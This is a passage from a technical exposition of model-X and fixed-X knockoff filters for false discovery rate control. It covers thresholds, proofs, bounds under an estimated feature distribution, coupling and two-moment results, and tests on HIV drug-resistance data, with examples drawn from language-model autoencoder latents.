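That is a much worse result for DeepPINK than Lu and colleagues reported, but a single data set is weak evidence of an average error rate. Independent features are also the easiest case for knockoffs. The theorem on FDR control covers one run of the filter, not a vote over ten runs. Liao and colleagues also resolve ties between a feature and its knockoff in the feature's favour, which breaks antisymmetry whenever a tie occurs, whereas Barber and Candès set $W_j$ to zero.

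The analyst trains all these networks anew on the features and knockoffs together. They are separate from the model under audit, which has no inputs for knockoffs. The selected features help predict the label, but the audited model may use different ones.

### Choosing the cut-off

The analyst must then choose a threshold $t$ and select the features with $W_j\ge t$. To estimate how many of these are null, the analyst counts the features with $W_j\le -t$, written $N_-(t)$. This estimate tends to be slightly too high because a few features that matter also have $W_j\le -t$.

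Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of all features with $W_j\ge t$. Barber and Candès propose two thresholds. The plain knockoff threshold $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{N_-(t)}{N_+(t)}\le q.$$

The knockoff+ threshold $\tau_+$ adds one to the count of negatives, so it is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+N_-(t)}{N_+(t)}\le q.$$

In both, $t$ runs over the non-zero absolute values of the $W_j$, and the analyst selects every feature with $W_j$ at or above the threshold. If no $t$ qualifies, the analyst selects no features.

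In this example, twelve features have $W$ = 6.1, 5.2, 4.8, 4.0, 3.7, 3.1, 2.6, −2.2, 1.9, −1.1, 0.8 and −0.4. The table gives the counts and both estimates of the false discovery proportion (FDP) as the threshold rises.

| Threshold $t$ | Features with $W\ge t$ | Features with $W\le -t$ | Plain estimate | Knockoff+ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
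| 1.1 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1.9 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2.6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3.1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

At $q=0.2$, the knockoff+ threshold is 2.6 and selects seven features, while the plain threshold is 1.9 and selects eight. At $q=0.1$, the plain threshold still selects seven, but knockoff+ selects none because its estimate of the false discovery proportion never falls below $1/7$.

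With three negative scores among these twelve features, the filter must return an empty list at $q=0.1$, whatever the size of the scores. The numerator of the knockoff+ estimate is at least 1, so any non-empty list must contain at least $1/q$ features, which is ten at $q=0.1$ and twenty at $q=0.05$. Here at most nine features could be selected. Similarly, if only six latents carry information about a label, an analyst using $q=0.1$ will usually get an empty list, however strong those six are.

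Dropping the extra 1 is no way out, because the plain threshold does not control the FDR. Suppose every feature is null. The largest $W$ in absolute value is then positive half the time, and whenever it is, the plain estimate reaches 0 at that value and the analyst selects at least one feature. Every selection is false, so the FDR is at least 50% whatever the target. What Barber and Candès prove for the plain threshold is

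$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{V}{R+1/q}\right]\le q,$$

where $V$ is the number of null features among the $R$ selected. With 200 selections at $q=0.1$, the added 10 hardly matters. With seven selections, it makes the denominator 17 instead of 7.

Published analyses do not always distinguish between the two thresholds. Liao and colleagues apply the plain threshold at $q=0.01$ to 30 measurements of breast tumours, and one version of their method selects 13. At that level, knockoff+ would have to select at least 100 measurements to select any. If its assumptions held, the plain bound would keep the average number of false selections at or below 1.3, which is useful but is not an FDR of 1%. Candès and colleagues also use the plain threshold throughout their simulations, but they say so and report that the FDR exceeded the target only slightly, and only when power was extremely low.

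### Why the error rate holds

The proof relies on the fact that swapping a null feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of features, knockoffs and responses unchanged. This holds because a null feature is independent of the response given the other features, and the analyst drew its knockoff without using the response. The swap flips the sign of $W_j$ and changes nothing else about the statistics. So given the absolute values of all the $W$s and the signs of the others, a null $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, which means the signs of the null $W$s are independent fair coin flips.

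Let $V_+$ and $V_-$ be the numbers of null features with $W\ge\tau_+$ and $W\le-\tau_+$, let $N_-$ be the number of all features with $W\le-\tau_+$, and let $R$ be the number selected. Since $V_-$ cannot exceed $N_-$,

$$\frac{V_+}{R}\;\le\;\frac{1+N_-}{R}\cdot\frac{V_+}{1+V_-}\;\le\;q\cdot\frac{V_+}{1+V_-}.$$

The second inequality is the definition of the knockoff+ threshold. It remains to show that $V_+/(1+V_-)$ is at most 1 on average.

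At the lowest threshold, all $p_0$ null features are included, and $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the numbers of heads and tails in $p_0$ fair coin flips. The average of $V_+/(1+V_-)$ is $1-2^{-p_0}$. As the threshold rises, null features drop out one at a time, and each remaining one is equally likely to be next. For example, if three positive and two negative nulls remain, the ratio is $3/3=1$. A positive one drops out next with probability $3/5$, which makes the ratio $2/3$, and a negative one with probability $2/5$, which makes it $3/2$, so the average is still 1. The average also stays the same for other counts, except that when no negatives remain, the ratio can only fall.

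The procedure decides where to stop using only the counts so far, without information about which of the remaining features will drop out next. The average ratio at the stopping point is therefore still at most 1, just as a gambler in a fair game cannot increase their expected winnings by choosing when to leave. Multiplying by $q$ gives the bound on the FDR, which holds for any number of observations and any relation between features and response.

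The feature distribution enters this argument only at the exchange of a null feature with its knockoff. Barber and colleagues isolate the step. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of $X_j$ given the other features, and $Q_j$ the one that the analyst used to make the knockoffs. For a null feature and any two values $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\Pr(X_j=a,\tilde X_j=b\mid X_{-j},\tilde X_{-j},Y)}{\Pr(X_j=b,\tilde X_j=a\mid X_{-j},\tilde X_{-j},Y)}=\frac{P_j(a)\,Q_j(b)}{Q_j(a)\,P_j(b)}.$$

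If $Q_j=P_j$, the ratio is 1 and the coin is fair. Suppose instead that a null latent is active on 10% of the reviews that have certain values of the other latents, but the analyst's distribution gives 5%. Among the reviews where exactly one of the latent and its knockoff is active, the odds that it is the latent are $(0.10\times0.95)/(0.05\times0.90)$, or about 2.1 to 1. The data alone then help identify which column is the original, and a statistic that responds to how often a column is active could favour the original without using the label. The rest of the proof is arithmetic about coin flips and holds if the flips are fair.

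When the feature distribution is known, simulations agree with the theory. Candès and colleagues generated yes-or-no responses from a logistic regression with 3,000 observations and 1,000 independent features, 60 of which affected the response. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to the textbook p-values, had an FDR above 50% when the target was 10%. Knockoffs kept the FDR within the target and had the highest power of the methods that did.

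### Getting past the minimum of 1/q

When knockoff+ selects no features, it uses none of the permitted false discovery rate. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) applies the unused allowance to a second test of each feature that knockoff+ did not select.

They split the FDR into one contribution per null feature, which is 1 divided by the length of the list if the feature is on it and 0 otherwise, averaged over repeated analyses. Each feature receives a budget for this contribution:

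$$b_j=\frac{q}{1+\#\{k:W_k\le -w^*\}}\quad\text{if }W_j\ge w^*,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $w^*$ is the knockoff+ threshold or the first threshold at which fewer than $1/q$ features remain, whichever comes first. Knockoff+ cannot select anything once fewer than $1/q$ features remain, so the procedure stops there rather than continuing until the ratio $V_+/(1+V_-)$ falls to zero. The budgets of the null features add up to at most $q$ times this ratio. The ratio's expected value is at most 1 at any such stopping point, so the expected total of the null budgets is at most $q$.

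The analyst then picks any second statistic $T_j$, such as the absolute correlation between the feature and the response. Holding the response and the other features fixed, the analyst redraws $X_j$ many times from its known conditional distribution and reruns the filter each time. These runs show the average contribution a null $X_j$ would make at any cut-off on $T_j$. The analyst uses the lowest cut-off that keeps this average within the average budget, and adds the feature to the list if its actual $T_j$ reaches that cut-off.

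In the example with twelve features at $q=0.1$, only nine have a positive $W$, so $w^*$ is the lowest threshold. Three features are negative at that threshold, so each of the nine has a budget of $0.1/4=0.025$. If redrawing one of the nine barely changes the other eleven scores, its $W$ will be positive about half the time, which makes its average budget about 0.0125. The second test can then select it if its $T_j$ is among the top 1.25% of the redraws. A Bonferroni correction would require the top 0.83%. The calibrated version can return one feature, or three, in this example, where knockoff+ had to return none.

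The calibrated list always includes everything on the knockoff+ list, and the FDR stays at or below $q$. This guarantee still holds if the analyst runs the second test on only a few features of interest, which takes much less computing. Luo, Fithian and Lei applied the fixed-X version, described below, to data on HIV mutations and resistance to 16 drugs. At $q=0.05$, ordinary knockoffs found almost nothing for any drug, while the calibrated version made a fair number of discoveries. They compared the results with a separate panel of mutations already associated with treatment.

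The evidence for calibrating model-X knockoffs is thinner. Calibration increased power slightly in two small simulations with a deliberately crude $T_j$. The shortcuts that keep its running time to a small multiple of the ordinary filter's rely on lasso scores, so an analyst who scores features with a neural network would have to find new shortcuts or retrain the network for every redraw of $X_j$. Calibration uses the feature distribution a second time to make these redraws, so it gives no protection if that distribution is wrong.

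### Fixed-X knockoffs

The original knockoffs of 2015 need no feature distribution at all. Barber and Candès treat the table of features as a fixed set of numbers, and put the assumptions on the response instead:

$$y=X\beta+z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The response must be a linear function of the features plus independent Gaussian noise with constant variance. The analyst does not need to know this variance. A feature is null if its coefficient is zero.

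The knockoffs now have to match the inner products between the actual columns. With each column scaled to length 1 and $\Sigma=X^\top X$, they must satisfy $\tilde X^\top\tilde X=\Sigma$ and $X^\top\tilde X=\Sigma-S$. The construction closely resembles the Gaussian recipe,

$$\tilde X=X(I-\Sigma^{-1}S)+UC,\qquad C^\top C=2S-S\Sigma^{-1}S,$$

except that $U$ replaces the random noise with $p$ directions at right angles to all the original columns and to one another. A table with $n$ rows has room for these only if $n\ge 2p$. When $n$ lies between $p$ and $2p$, Barber and Candès estimate the noise level and add artificial rows, with zeros for the features and simulated noise for the response, which makes the guarantee approximate. With fewer observations than features, the method does not work.

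The coin flips are fair here because exchanging a null column with its knockoff preserves all the inner products among the columns and, since the noise is Gaussian, the distribution of the columns' inner products with $y$. The statistic must therefore depend on the data only through those inner products. A lasso with a penalty set in advance meets this requirement, but random forests, neural networks and a lasso with a penalty chosen by ordinary cross-validation do not.

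Sample size is rarely the obstacle for latents. An analyst with 512 latents needs 1,024 labelled texts, and even a full dictionary of 32,768 latents needs only 65,536. The noise also does not have to be perfectly Gaussian in practice. When Luo, Fithian and Lei simulated noise with much heavier tails, the FDR stayed below the target of 0.2. But the responses in those simulations were still linear in the features. A label for whether a review is favourable takes only two values, and there is no reason to expect its probability to be a linear function of a few hundred latents.

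Mixing fixed-X and model-X knockoffs loses the guarantees of both. Liao and colleagues build their knockoffs with the fixed-X formula, then score them with a neural network on categorical responses that another neural network generated. For independent Gaussian features this does little harm, because the formula gives nearly the same knockoffs as the Gaussian recipe. With strongly skewed features, their FDR rose above the target of 0.1, and they suggest model-X knockoffs as a remedy. Model-X knockoffs allow any response and any scoring model, but the analyst has to supply the joint distribution of the features.

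## How far an estimated feature distribution can raise the false discovery rate

If the analyst estimates the feature distribution, the signs of the null features' scores are no longer fair coin flips, and the FDR can rise above the target. How far it can rise depends on the size of the estimation error, the number of labelled observations, and what the feature statistic can detect.

Barber and colleagues proved the most general result on how far an estimated feature distribution can raise the false discovery rate. In their setting, the analyst makes knockoffs from an estimated or assumed distribution, called the working distribution. The knockoffs would have the swap property if the features followed the working distribution, but the real features follow a different one. The result requires only the working distribution of each feature given the others, $Q_j$, which an analyst can get by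 regressing each feature on all the rest. It holds even if no joint distribution could produce all of these regressions. But the analyst must settle on $Q_j$ without using the data on which the filter will run, which in practice means estimating it from other texts or patients.

### How small errors add up

In the earlier example of a null latent that is active on 10% of reviews when the analyst's distribution gives 5%, a review where only one of the pair is active favours the latent at about 2.1 to 1. One such review is weak evidence about which column is the original, but a data set contains many, and the odds multiply. Barber and colleagues measure the accumulated evidence by an observed divergence for each feature,

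$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j=\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{P_j(X_{ij}\mid X_{i,-j})\;Q_j(\tilde X_{ij}\mid X_{i,-j})}{Q_j(X_{ij}\mid X_{i,-j})\;P_j(\tilde X_{ij}\mid X_{i,-j})},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in observation $i$, and $P_j$ is the feature's true distribution given the others. Imagine someone who knows $P_j$ and sees both columns, all the other features and the response. If $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j=\varepsilon$, that person should give odds of $e^\varepsilon$ to 1 that the original column is the original. At zero, they could only guess. The divergence can be negative in a particular data set, when the knockoff happens to look more like the real thing, but its average is never negative.

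The sum runs over the labelled observations, so a fixed error in $Q_j$ does more harm in a larger data set. In the simplest case, the latent is independent of all the others, so its knockoff is a fresh draw from the assumed distribution. Suppose the latent's true rate of activity is 10% and there are 1,000 reviews.

| Assumed rate | Average divergence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 8.8 |
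| 9% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 9.9% | 0.011 | 0.15 |

With 10,000 reviews, the averages would be ten times as large and the standard deviations about three times as large. The two columns are clearly different at an assumed rate of 5%, but at 9.9% they are hard to tell apart in 1,000 reviews, and almost all of the difference between them is due to chance.

### The bound

For the knockoff+ threshold, Barber and colleagues prove that

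$$\mathrm{FDR}\;\le\;\min_{\varepsilon\ge0}\Big\{q\,e^{\varepsilon}+\Pr\big(\max_{j\text{ null}}\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j>\varepsilon\big)\Big\}.$$

At $q=0.1$, the term $q\,e^\varepsilon$ is 0.111 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 0.165 for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 0.272 for $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=2.3$ it reaches about 1, and the bound no longer limits the false discovery rate. The bound also adds the probability that some null feature has a divergence above $\varepsilon$. If that probability is 3% at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound is 0.195.

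Even a small estimation error can make the bound large, because the bound depends on the maximum over all null features. Suppose that 462 null latents are each active on 10% of reviews, and the analyst estimates 9.9% for every one. Under a normal approximation, the best value of the bound is about 0.20 with 1,000 reviews, twice the target, and about 0.69 with 10,000.

The proof for exact knockoffs relies on the signs of the null features' statistics behaving like fair coin flips, which they may not do when the feature distribution is estimated. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is still at most $q \cdot V_+/(1+V_-)$, where $V_+$ is the number of null features with statistics above the threshold and $V_-$ is the number with statistics below minus the threshold. But the average of $V_+/(1+V_-)$ can now exceed 1, so Barber and colleagues treat the features one at a time.

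For a null feature $j$, let $T_j$ be the threshold that the filter would choose if $W_j$ were positive, with its size and all the other scores unchanged. This threshold does not depend on the actual sign of $W_j$, and it is the real threshold whenever the filter selects $j$. Once the size of $W_j$ and the other scores are fixed, only the sign is left to chance. Among cases where the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, a positive sign is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely as a negative one. Hence

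$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{W_j\ge T_j,\ \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j\le\varepsilon\}}{1+V_-^{(j)}}\right]\le e^\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{W_j\le-T_j\}}{1+V_-^{(j)}}\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $V_-^{(j)}$ counts the other null features with scores at or below $-T_j$. On the right-hand side, feature $j$ is itself one of the negatives, so the denominator is simply the number of null negatives. If there are four of them, each contributes a quarter. They all have the same $T_j$, so the sum over features is at most 1, which leaves the factor $e^\varepsilon$.

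Besides bounding the FDR, this argument shows that, for any $\varepsilon$, null features with a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ make up on average at most a fraction $q\,e^\varepsilon$ of the selected features. A few features with very poor knockoffs may be selected, but the bound still holds for the rest.

An analyst cannot compute the bound for a particular data set, because the divergence depends on the true distribution $P_j$, which is unknown. To get a limit on the FDR from the theorem, the analyst has to assume something about the quality of the estimate.

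### How much data the estimate needs

Suppose the analyst can assume that no single observation ever contributes more than $\delta$ to the divergence. Barber and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-1/p$, the largest divergence among $p$ features is then at most

$$\frac{n\delta^2}{2}+2\delta\sqrt{n\log p}.$$

With 512 latents, 1,000 reviews and a target FDR of 0.1, $\delta=0.01$ gives a bound on the FDR of about 0.51. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.119, but with 10,000 reviews the same $\delta$ gives 0.168. To keep the bound near the target, $\delta$ has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n\log p}$.

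For Gaussian features this becomes a condition on sample size. The conditional distributions of a Gaussian depend on the inverse of the covariance matrix, in which a zero means that two features are independent given all the others. Suppose each column of this matrix has at most $s$ non-zero entries. The analyst estimates it from $N$ unlabelled observations with the graphical lasso, which penalises non-zero entries much as the ordinary lasso penalises coefficients. Under some further conditions, the error in a column is of order $\sqrt{s\log p/N}$. The largest divergence is of the order of this error times $\sqrt{n\log p}$, so it vanishes if

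$$N\gg n\,s\,\log^2 p.$$

With 1,000 labelled reviews, 512 latents and $s=10$, the right-hand side is about 390,000. The condition omits constants, so this figure only indicates the scale. An analyst who doubles the labelled reviews should also double the unlabelled ones.

Collecting enough samples to estimate the feature distribution is relatively easy for a language model. Labels are expensive, but the estimate doesn't need them, and anyone with access to the model can run it on another million texts and record the latents. Assuming the features are Gaussian is a much bigger problem, because more texts cannot make that assumption true.

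An analyst who knows the family of the distribution but not its parameters can also avoid estimation error altogether by conditioning on a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the parameters. For a Gaussian, the sample means and covariances are such a summary. Given the summary's observed value, the distribution of the feature table no longer depends on the unknown parameters, so the analyst can draw knockoffs that satisfy the swap property conditionally on the summary. FDR control is then exact at any sample size, and the number of unknown parameters can be as large as the order of $p$ times the number of observations, including unlabelled ones. But if the assumed family is wrong, this guarantee fails too.

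### Whether a better proof could give a smaller bound

Barber and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that, for some feature, the divergence is at least $\varepsilon$ with probability $c$. Then there is a response and a selection procedure that has an FDR of exactly $q$ if $Q_j$ is correct, but an FDR of at least

$$q\big(1+c\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon})\big)$$

if the true distribution is $P_j$. At $q=0.1$, with $c$ close to 1, the two results compare as follows.

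| $\varepsilon$ | Upper bound, $q\,e^\varepsilon$ | FDR that some procedure reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.163 |

For small divergences the figures nearly match, so no better proof could remove the inflation for all procedures. For large divergences they differ, because the right-hand column can never exceed twice the target. The procedure in the converse isn't a knockoff filter but a hypothesis test built to exploit the error in $Q_j$, and nobody would use it in practice. A lasso selects columns that predict the response, and isn't designed to detect that one column is active slightly more often than its copy. Barber and colleagues therefore expect the FDR in practice to be well below their bound.

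The theory also assumes that $P_j$ and $Q_j$ allow the same set of values. This rules out Gaussian knockoffs for features that are often exactly zero, as an autoencoder's latents are, or that only take the values 0 and 1. A single observation is enough to distinguish a binary feature from its Gaussian knockoff, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Yet Gaussian knockoffs for binary features often work well, and explaining this requires a theory that accounts for the information the statistic uses.

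### Comparing the knockoffs themselves

Barber and colleagues showed that their bound still holds if one replaces the divergence with a measure of how well one can tell from the scores alone which column is the original. If the scores use the data only through each column's inner product with the response, this inner product only needs to have nearly the same distribution for a null feature and its knockoff, even if the two columns of $n$ values are easy to tell apart. They left finding statistics for which this gives a useful bound to later work.

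Fan, Gao and Lv (2023), in *ARK*, take a different route, which starts from the fact that knockoffs are random. Even with the true distribution, two runs of the same recipe give different knockoffs, so there are many perfect sets. Fan and colleagues ask whether one of these sets lies close, value by value, to the knockoffs that the analyst actually made. This technique is called coupling. For Gaussian features, the perfect partner uses the same random noise as the analyst's knockoffs but the true covariance matrix in place of the estimated one, so the two differ only through the error in the estimate. The distance that matters is

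$$\Delta=\max_j\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\big\|\hat X_j-\tilde X_j\big\|_2,$$

where $\hat X_j$ is the column that the analyst made and $\tilde X_j$ its perfect partner. The partner only has to exist, and nobody needs to compute it.

If the columns are close, so are the feature statistics, and the counts of features above and below any threshold barely change. Fan and colleagues use this to prove that the FDR is at most $q$ in the limit as the sample grows. Their proof requires several conditions on the perfect scores: the number of features with clearly positive scores must grow without limit, the scores of null features must depend only weakly on one another, and very few non-null features may have strongly negative scores. They also prove a corresponding result for the probability of making $k$ or more false selections.

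The main example shows how different the two theories can be. The features follow a multivariate $t$-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian and approaches it as $\nu$ grows. The analyst wrongly assumes a Gaussian with the same variances. Dividing a Gaussian vector by a random number that is usually near 1 gives an observation from the $t$-distribution. A perfect knockoff divides its noise by the same random number. The analyst's knockoff omits this step, so the distance between the two knockoffs is of order $1/\sqrt\nu$.

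The divergence in this example is of order $np/(\nu(\nu+p))$. For it to vanish, $\nu^2$ must be much larger than $n\min(n,p)$, so the features must come ever closer to Gaussian as the data grow. The coupling argument instead requires

$$\nu\gg s^2(\log p)^{2+2/\gamma},$$

where $s$ is now the number of features with non-zero coefficients in a linear model and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The sample size does not appear in it, although a separate condition keeps $s$ small compared with $\sqrt n$. For sparse problems in very large data sets this is a great improvement.

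At ordinary sizes, the coupling condition can be the stricter of the two. With $n=p=10{,}000$ and $s=10$, the divergence condition requires $\nu$ to be much larger than 10,000, while the right-hand side of the coupling condition is over 700,000. Both conditions leave out constants, so neither number is a requirement for an actual data set. The coupling condition's advantage lies in how the conditions grow, so an analyst with one data set of fixed size cannot infer a smaller FDR from it.

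### Why the statistic matters

How good the knockoffs must be in Fan and colleagues' analysis depends heavily on how the analyst scores the features. They study two statistics. The first is a feature's absolute marginal correlation with the response minus that of its knockoff. The second uses coefficients from a debiased lasso, which corrects the lasso's estimates for the shrinkage caused by the penalty.

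With marginal correlations, $\Delta$ has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which will probably require estimating the feature distribution from a separate sample much larger than $n$. With debiased lasso coefficients, $\Delta\,s\,(\log p)^{1+1/\gamma}$ only has to go to zero, and the analyst can estimate the distribution from the same data that the filter uses. This is common practice, but the analysis by Barber and colleagues does not allow it.

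Scores based on marginal correlation are sensitive to errors in the estimated covariance because a null feature can be correlated with the response through an important feature. Its knockoff must reproduce that correlation, so any error in the estimated covariance directly affects the score. A regression that includes the important feature removes most of this correlation from both the null feature and its knockoff before comparing them. If the features are independent, null features have no such correlation with the response, so the estimated covariance can be much less accurate when marginal correlations are used.

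For marginal correlations, Fan and colleagues allow the response to be any function of the relevant features plus independent noise, but assume Gaussian features. For the debiased lasso, they assume a linear model and extend the results to generalised linear models such as logistic regression. They also cover features that become Gaussian when each is transformed separately, but the analyst then has to estimate all the transformations, and the proof requires far more observations than features. None of these theorems covers random forests or neural networks as the scoring model.

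### Knockoffs that match only two moments

Coupling cannot explain why Gaussian knockoffs work for binary features. If a feature takes the values $-1$ and $1$ with equal probability, any perfect knockoff of it takes the same two values. A Gaussian column therefore differs from every perfect knockoff column by an amount that does not shrink as the sample size grows.

A marginal correlation, however, adds up a feature's values over all the observations. Take independent features with mean 0 and score them by

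$$W_j=\frac{|X_j^\top y|}{\|y\|_2}-\frac{|\tilde X_j^\top y|}{\|y\|_2}.$$

For a null feature, $X_j^\top y/\|y\|_2$ is a weighted sum of many independent values, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian, with the same variance as $X_j$. The Gaussian knockoff's sum has exactly this Gaussian distribution, so $W_j$ is about as likely to be positive as negative, even though the two columns have clearly different distributions. The knockoffs therefore only need to match the features' means and covariances.

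This reasoning leads to a theorem that Gaussian knockoffs matching the first two moments control the FDR asymptotically for three statistics: differences in marginal correlations, in ordinary least-squares coefficients and in debiased lasso coefficients. The proof has to show that the ratio between the probabilities of a large positive and a large negative score is close to 1 far out in the tails, because the filter sets its threshold there. This is much harder than proving an ordinary central limit theorem. As with coupling, the number of strong features must grow without limit.

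The conditions can be severe. For independent features from a $t$-distribution, as few as three degrees of freedom are enough, whereas the coupling argument needs a number that grows. However, $p\log n$ must be much smaller than $\sqrt n$, and with 512 features the two are equal at nearly 90 million observations. The debiased lasso allows more features than observations, but its condition contains the factor $\log^7(np)/\sqrt n$, which must go to zero and is still about three million when $n=p=1{,}000$. Theorems of this kind explain why a method works as the sample grows, but they give no error bound for a particular data set.

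Simulations at ordinary sizes are more encouraging than these numbers. One set used 300 or 600 binary features, 40 of which affected the response, and between 150 and 600 observations. The response was linear in half of the settings and nonlinear in the other half. At a target of 0.2, the FDR over 100 repetitions ranged from 0.12 to 0.216 and exceeded the target in five of 48 combinations of setting and statistic. The debiased lasso found all 40 features in every linear setting with at least 300 observations, while marginal correlations found between 22% and 80% of them. The knockoffs used either the exact means and covariances or estimates from 100,000 additional observations, so the simulations test the effect of assuming the wrong distribution shape when the means and covariances have hardly any error.

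In practice the analyst also has to estimate the moments. For statistics such as the debiased lasso in a linear model, Gaussian knockoffs with the true moments already control the FDR asymptotically. The coupling argument can extend this result to knockoffs with estimated moments, which lie close to those with the true moments if the estimate of the inverse covariance matrix is good. So neither set needs to be close to perfect knockoffs. The published argument for this extension is an outline, not a complete proof.

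### Dependence that covariances miss

Two moments are not enough for every response, and a small example shows how badly they can fail. Let $X_1$ be standard normal and let

$$X_2=0.8\,\frac{X_1^2-1}{\sqrt2}+0.6\,Z,\qquad Y=X_1^2+\text{noise},$$

where $Z$ and the noise are independent standard normal variables. $X_2$ is null, because it contains nothing about $Y$ beyond what $X_1$ already determines. It is also uncorrelated with $X_1$, so the Gaussian recipe treats the two as independent and makes a knockoff of $X_2$ that is pure noise.

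The correlation with $Y$ is 0.65 for $X_2$ and zero for its knockoff, so $X_2$ will almost always score higher than its knockoff, and more data will make this more certain. A lasso also wrongly favors $X_2$, because $X_2$ is the best linear substitute for $X_1^2$ among the columns. A proper knockoff would have to be as strongly related to $X_1^2$ as $X_2$ is, so its correlation with $Y$ would also be 0.65. With many features like $X_2$, most discoveries could be false even if every covariance were exactly right.

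This doesn't contradict the theorem on two moments. For marginal correlations, the theorem excludes features with such hidden dependence, and for regression coefficients it assumes a linear response, which rules out $X_1^2$. But an analyst of latents can rarely check either condition. Flexible scoring models add another risk because their scores can depend on the shape of a column's distribution as well as its covariances. For instance, a random forest tends to favour columns with many distinct values because they offer more places to split the data. With binary features and Gaussian knockoffs, this would favour the knockoffs, and the analyst would mostly lose power. A different mismatch could favour the originals and raise the FDR.

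### A test on HIV mutations

Data on drug resistance in HIV provide a check with real binary features. Each feature records whether a virus sample carries a particular mutation, and the response is the logarithm of the increase in resistance measured in a laboratory. The data cover seven protease inhibitors, a class of HIV drugs, with 328 to 842 samples and 147 to 207 mutations per drug. For each drug, statisticians drew 200 samples at random, made Gaussian knockoffs, ran the filter at $q=0.2$, and repeated this 100 times.

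The debiased lasso kept the average FDP below the target for all seven drugs but had the lowest power of the three statistics. Marginal correlations slightly exceeded the target for a few drugs, which could be due to the limited number of repetitions. Distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear dependence, had the highest power, and its FDR was generally within the target. Its higher power suggests that resistance depends on the mutations in ways a linear model misses. However, the theorem does not cover distance correlation, because this statistic depends on more than two moments.

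The true set of relevant mutations is unknown, so to calculate these error rates, the statisticians followed Barber and Candès in counting a selection as correct if it was on the panel of treatment-associated mutations, which comes from a different type of study. The panel may omit a mutation that causes resistance, in which case a correct selection counts as false. It may also include a mutation that is null given the others, in which case a false selection counts as correct.

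Two random subsamples of 200 from a set of 328 have about 122 samples in common, so the repetitions are not fully independent. The average therefore describes repeated draws from one collection of viruses, and results could vary more across new collections. Still, Gaussian knockoffs for binary data kept the false discovery rate far below what an infinite divergence would permit, which is good evidence that the worst case poorly predicts the error rate for simple statistics.

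### Using p-values after all

Another procedure is available if the response follows a linear model. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in High-Dimensional Linear Models Using Model-X Knockoffs* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits a debiased regression to the features and knockoffs together, then computes two p-values for each feature from the coefficients. The paper proves that one of the two sets of test statistics is asymptotically independent across features, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applies to its p-values. The other set can screen out unpromising features beforehand.

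The knockoff covariance matrix shows where such independence can come from. Let $\hat d_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ minus that of its knockoff. In a regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance matrix of these differences is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,S^{-1},$$

and $S$ is diagonal, however strongly the features are correlated. If the analyst has the wrong covariances, the off-diagonal terms no longer cancel.

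Chang and colleagues point out that the usual estimate of the false discovery proportion is a ratio of counts, which becomes unstable when the counts are small. In their simulations, the p-values helped most when signals were weak, samples were small and the target false discovery rate was low, which are the conditions under which knockoff+ often selects no features. However, using the p-values again requires assumptions about how the response depends on the features.

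The table sets the guarantees side by side.

| Approach | Main assumption | Type of guarantee | Statistics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model-X knockoffs | The feature distribution is known | FDR at most $q$ at any sample size | Any antisymmetric statistic |
| Knockoffs given a sufficient statistic | The family of the feature distribution is known, but not its parameters | FDR at most $q$ at any sample size | Any antisymmetric statistic |
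| Divergence bound of Barber and colleagues | A separately estimated distribution with the same possible values as the true one | Upper bound at any sample size, above $q$ unless the estimate is exact | Any antisymmetric statistic |
| Coupling argument of Fan and colleagues | Perfect knockoffs exist close to the actual ones, and the number of strong features grows | FDR at most $q$ in the limit | Marginal correlation, debiased lasso |
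| Matching two moments | Restricted dependence among features or a linear response, and a growing number of strong features | FDR at most $q$ in the limit | Marginal correlation, least squares, debiased lasso |
| P-values of Chang and colleagues | A linear model for the response | FDR at most $q$ in the limit | Paired tests from a debiased regression |

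## Building knockoffs from data and checking them

The theorems on estimated distributions do not settle which generator to use on a particular table of features, or how to check whether its knockoffs are good enough. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from simulations and from experiments that combine real features with an artificial response.

### Gaussian knockoffs with estimated covariances

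The simplest generator is the Gaussian recipe with estimated means and covariances. Candès and colleagues tested it on 800 observations of 1,500 Gaussian features, with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours and a yes-or-no response that depended on 50 of the features. They estimated the covariance matrix from the same 800 observations with the graphical lasso. The estimate's error was nearly 50% of the true matrix's size, yet the FDR and power were almost the same as with the true covariances. As they made the estimate steadily worse by blending the true matrix with the raw sample covariances, the FDR stayed at or below the 10% target. Even when the error was close to 100%, the filter had lost only about a fifth of its power.

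When there are more features than observations, the sample covariance matrix has directions of zero variance, and the knockoffs that the recipe makes from it are exact copies of the originals. Every score is then zero and the filter selects nothing. Overfitting of this kind therefore moves knockoffs towards their originals, which reduces power but doesn't weaken error control. This reasoning doesn't extend to other estimation errors.

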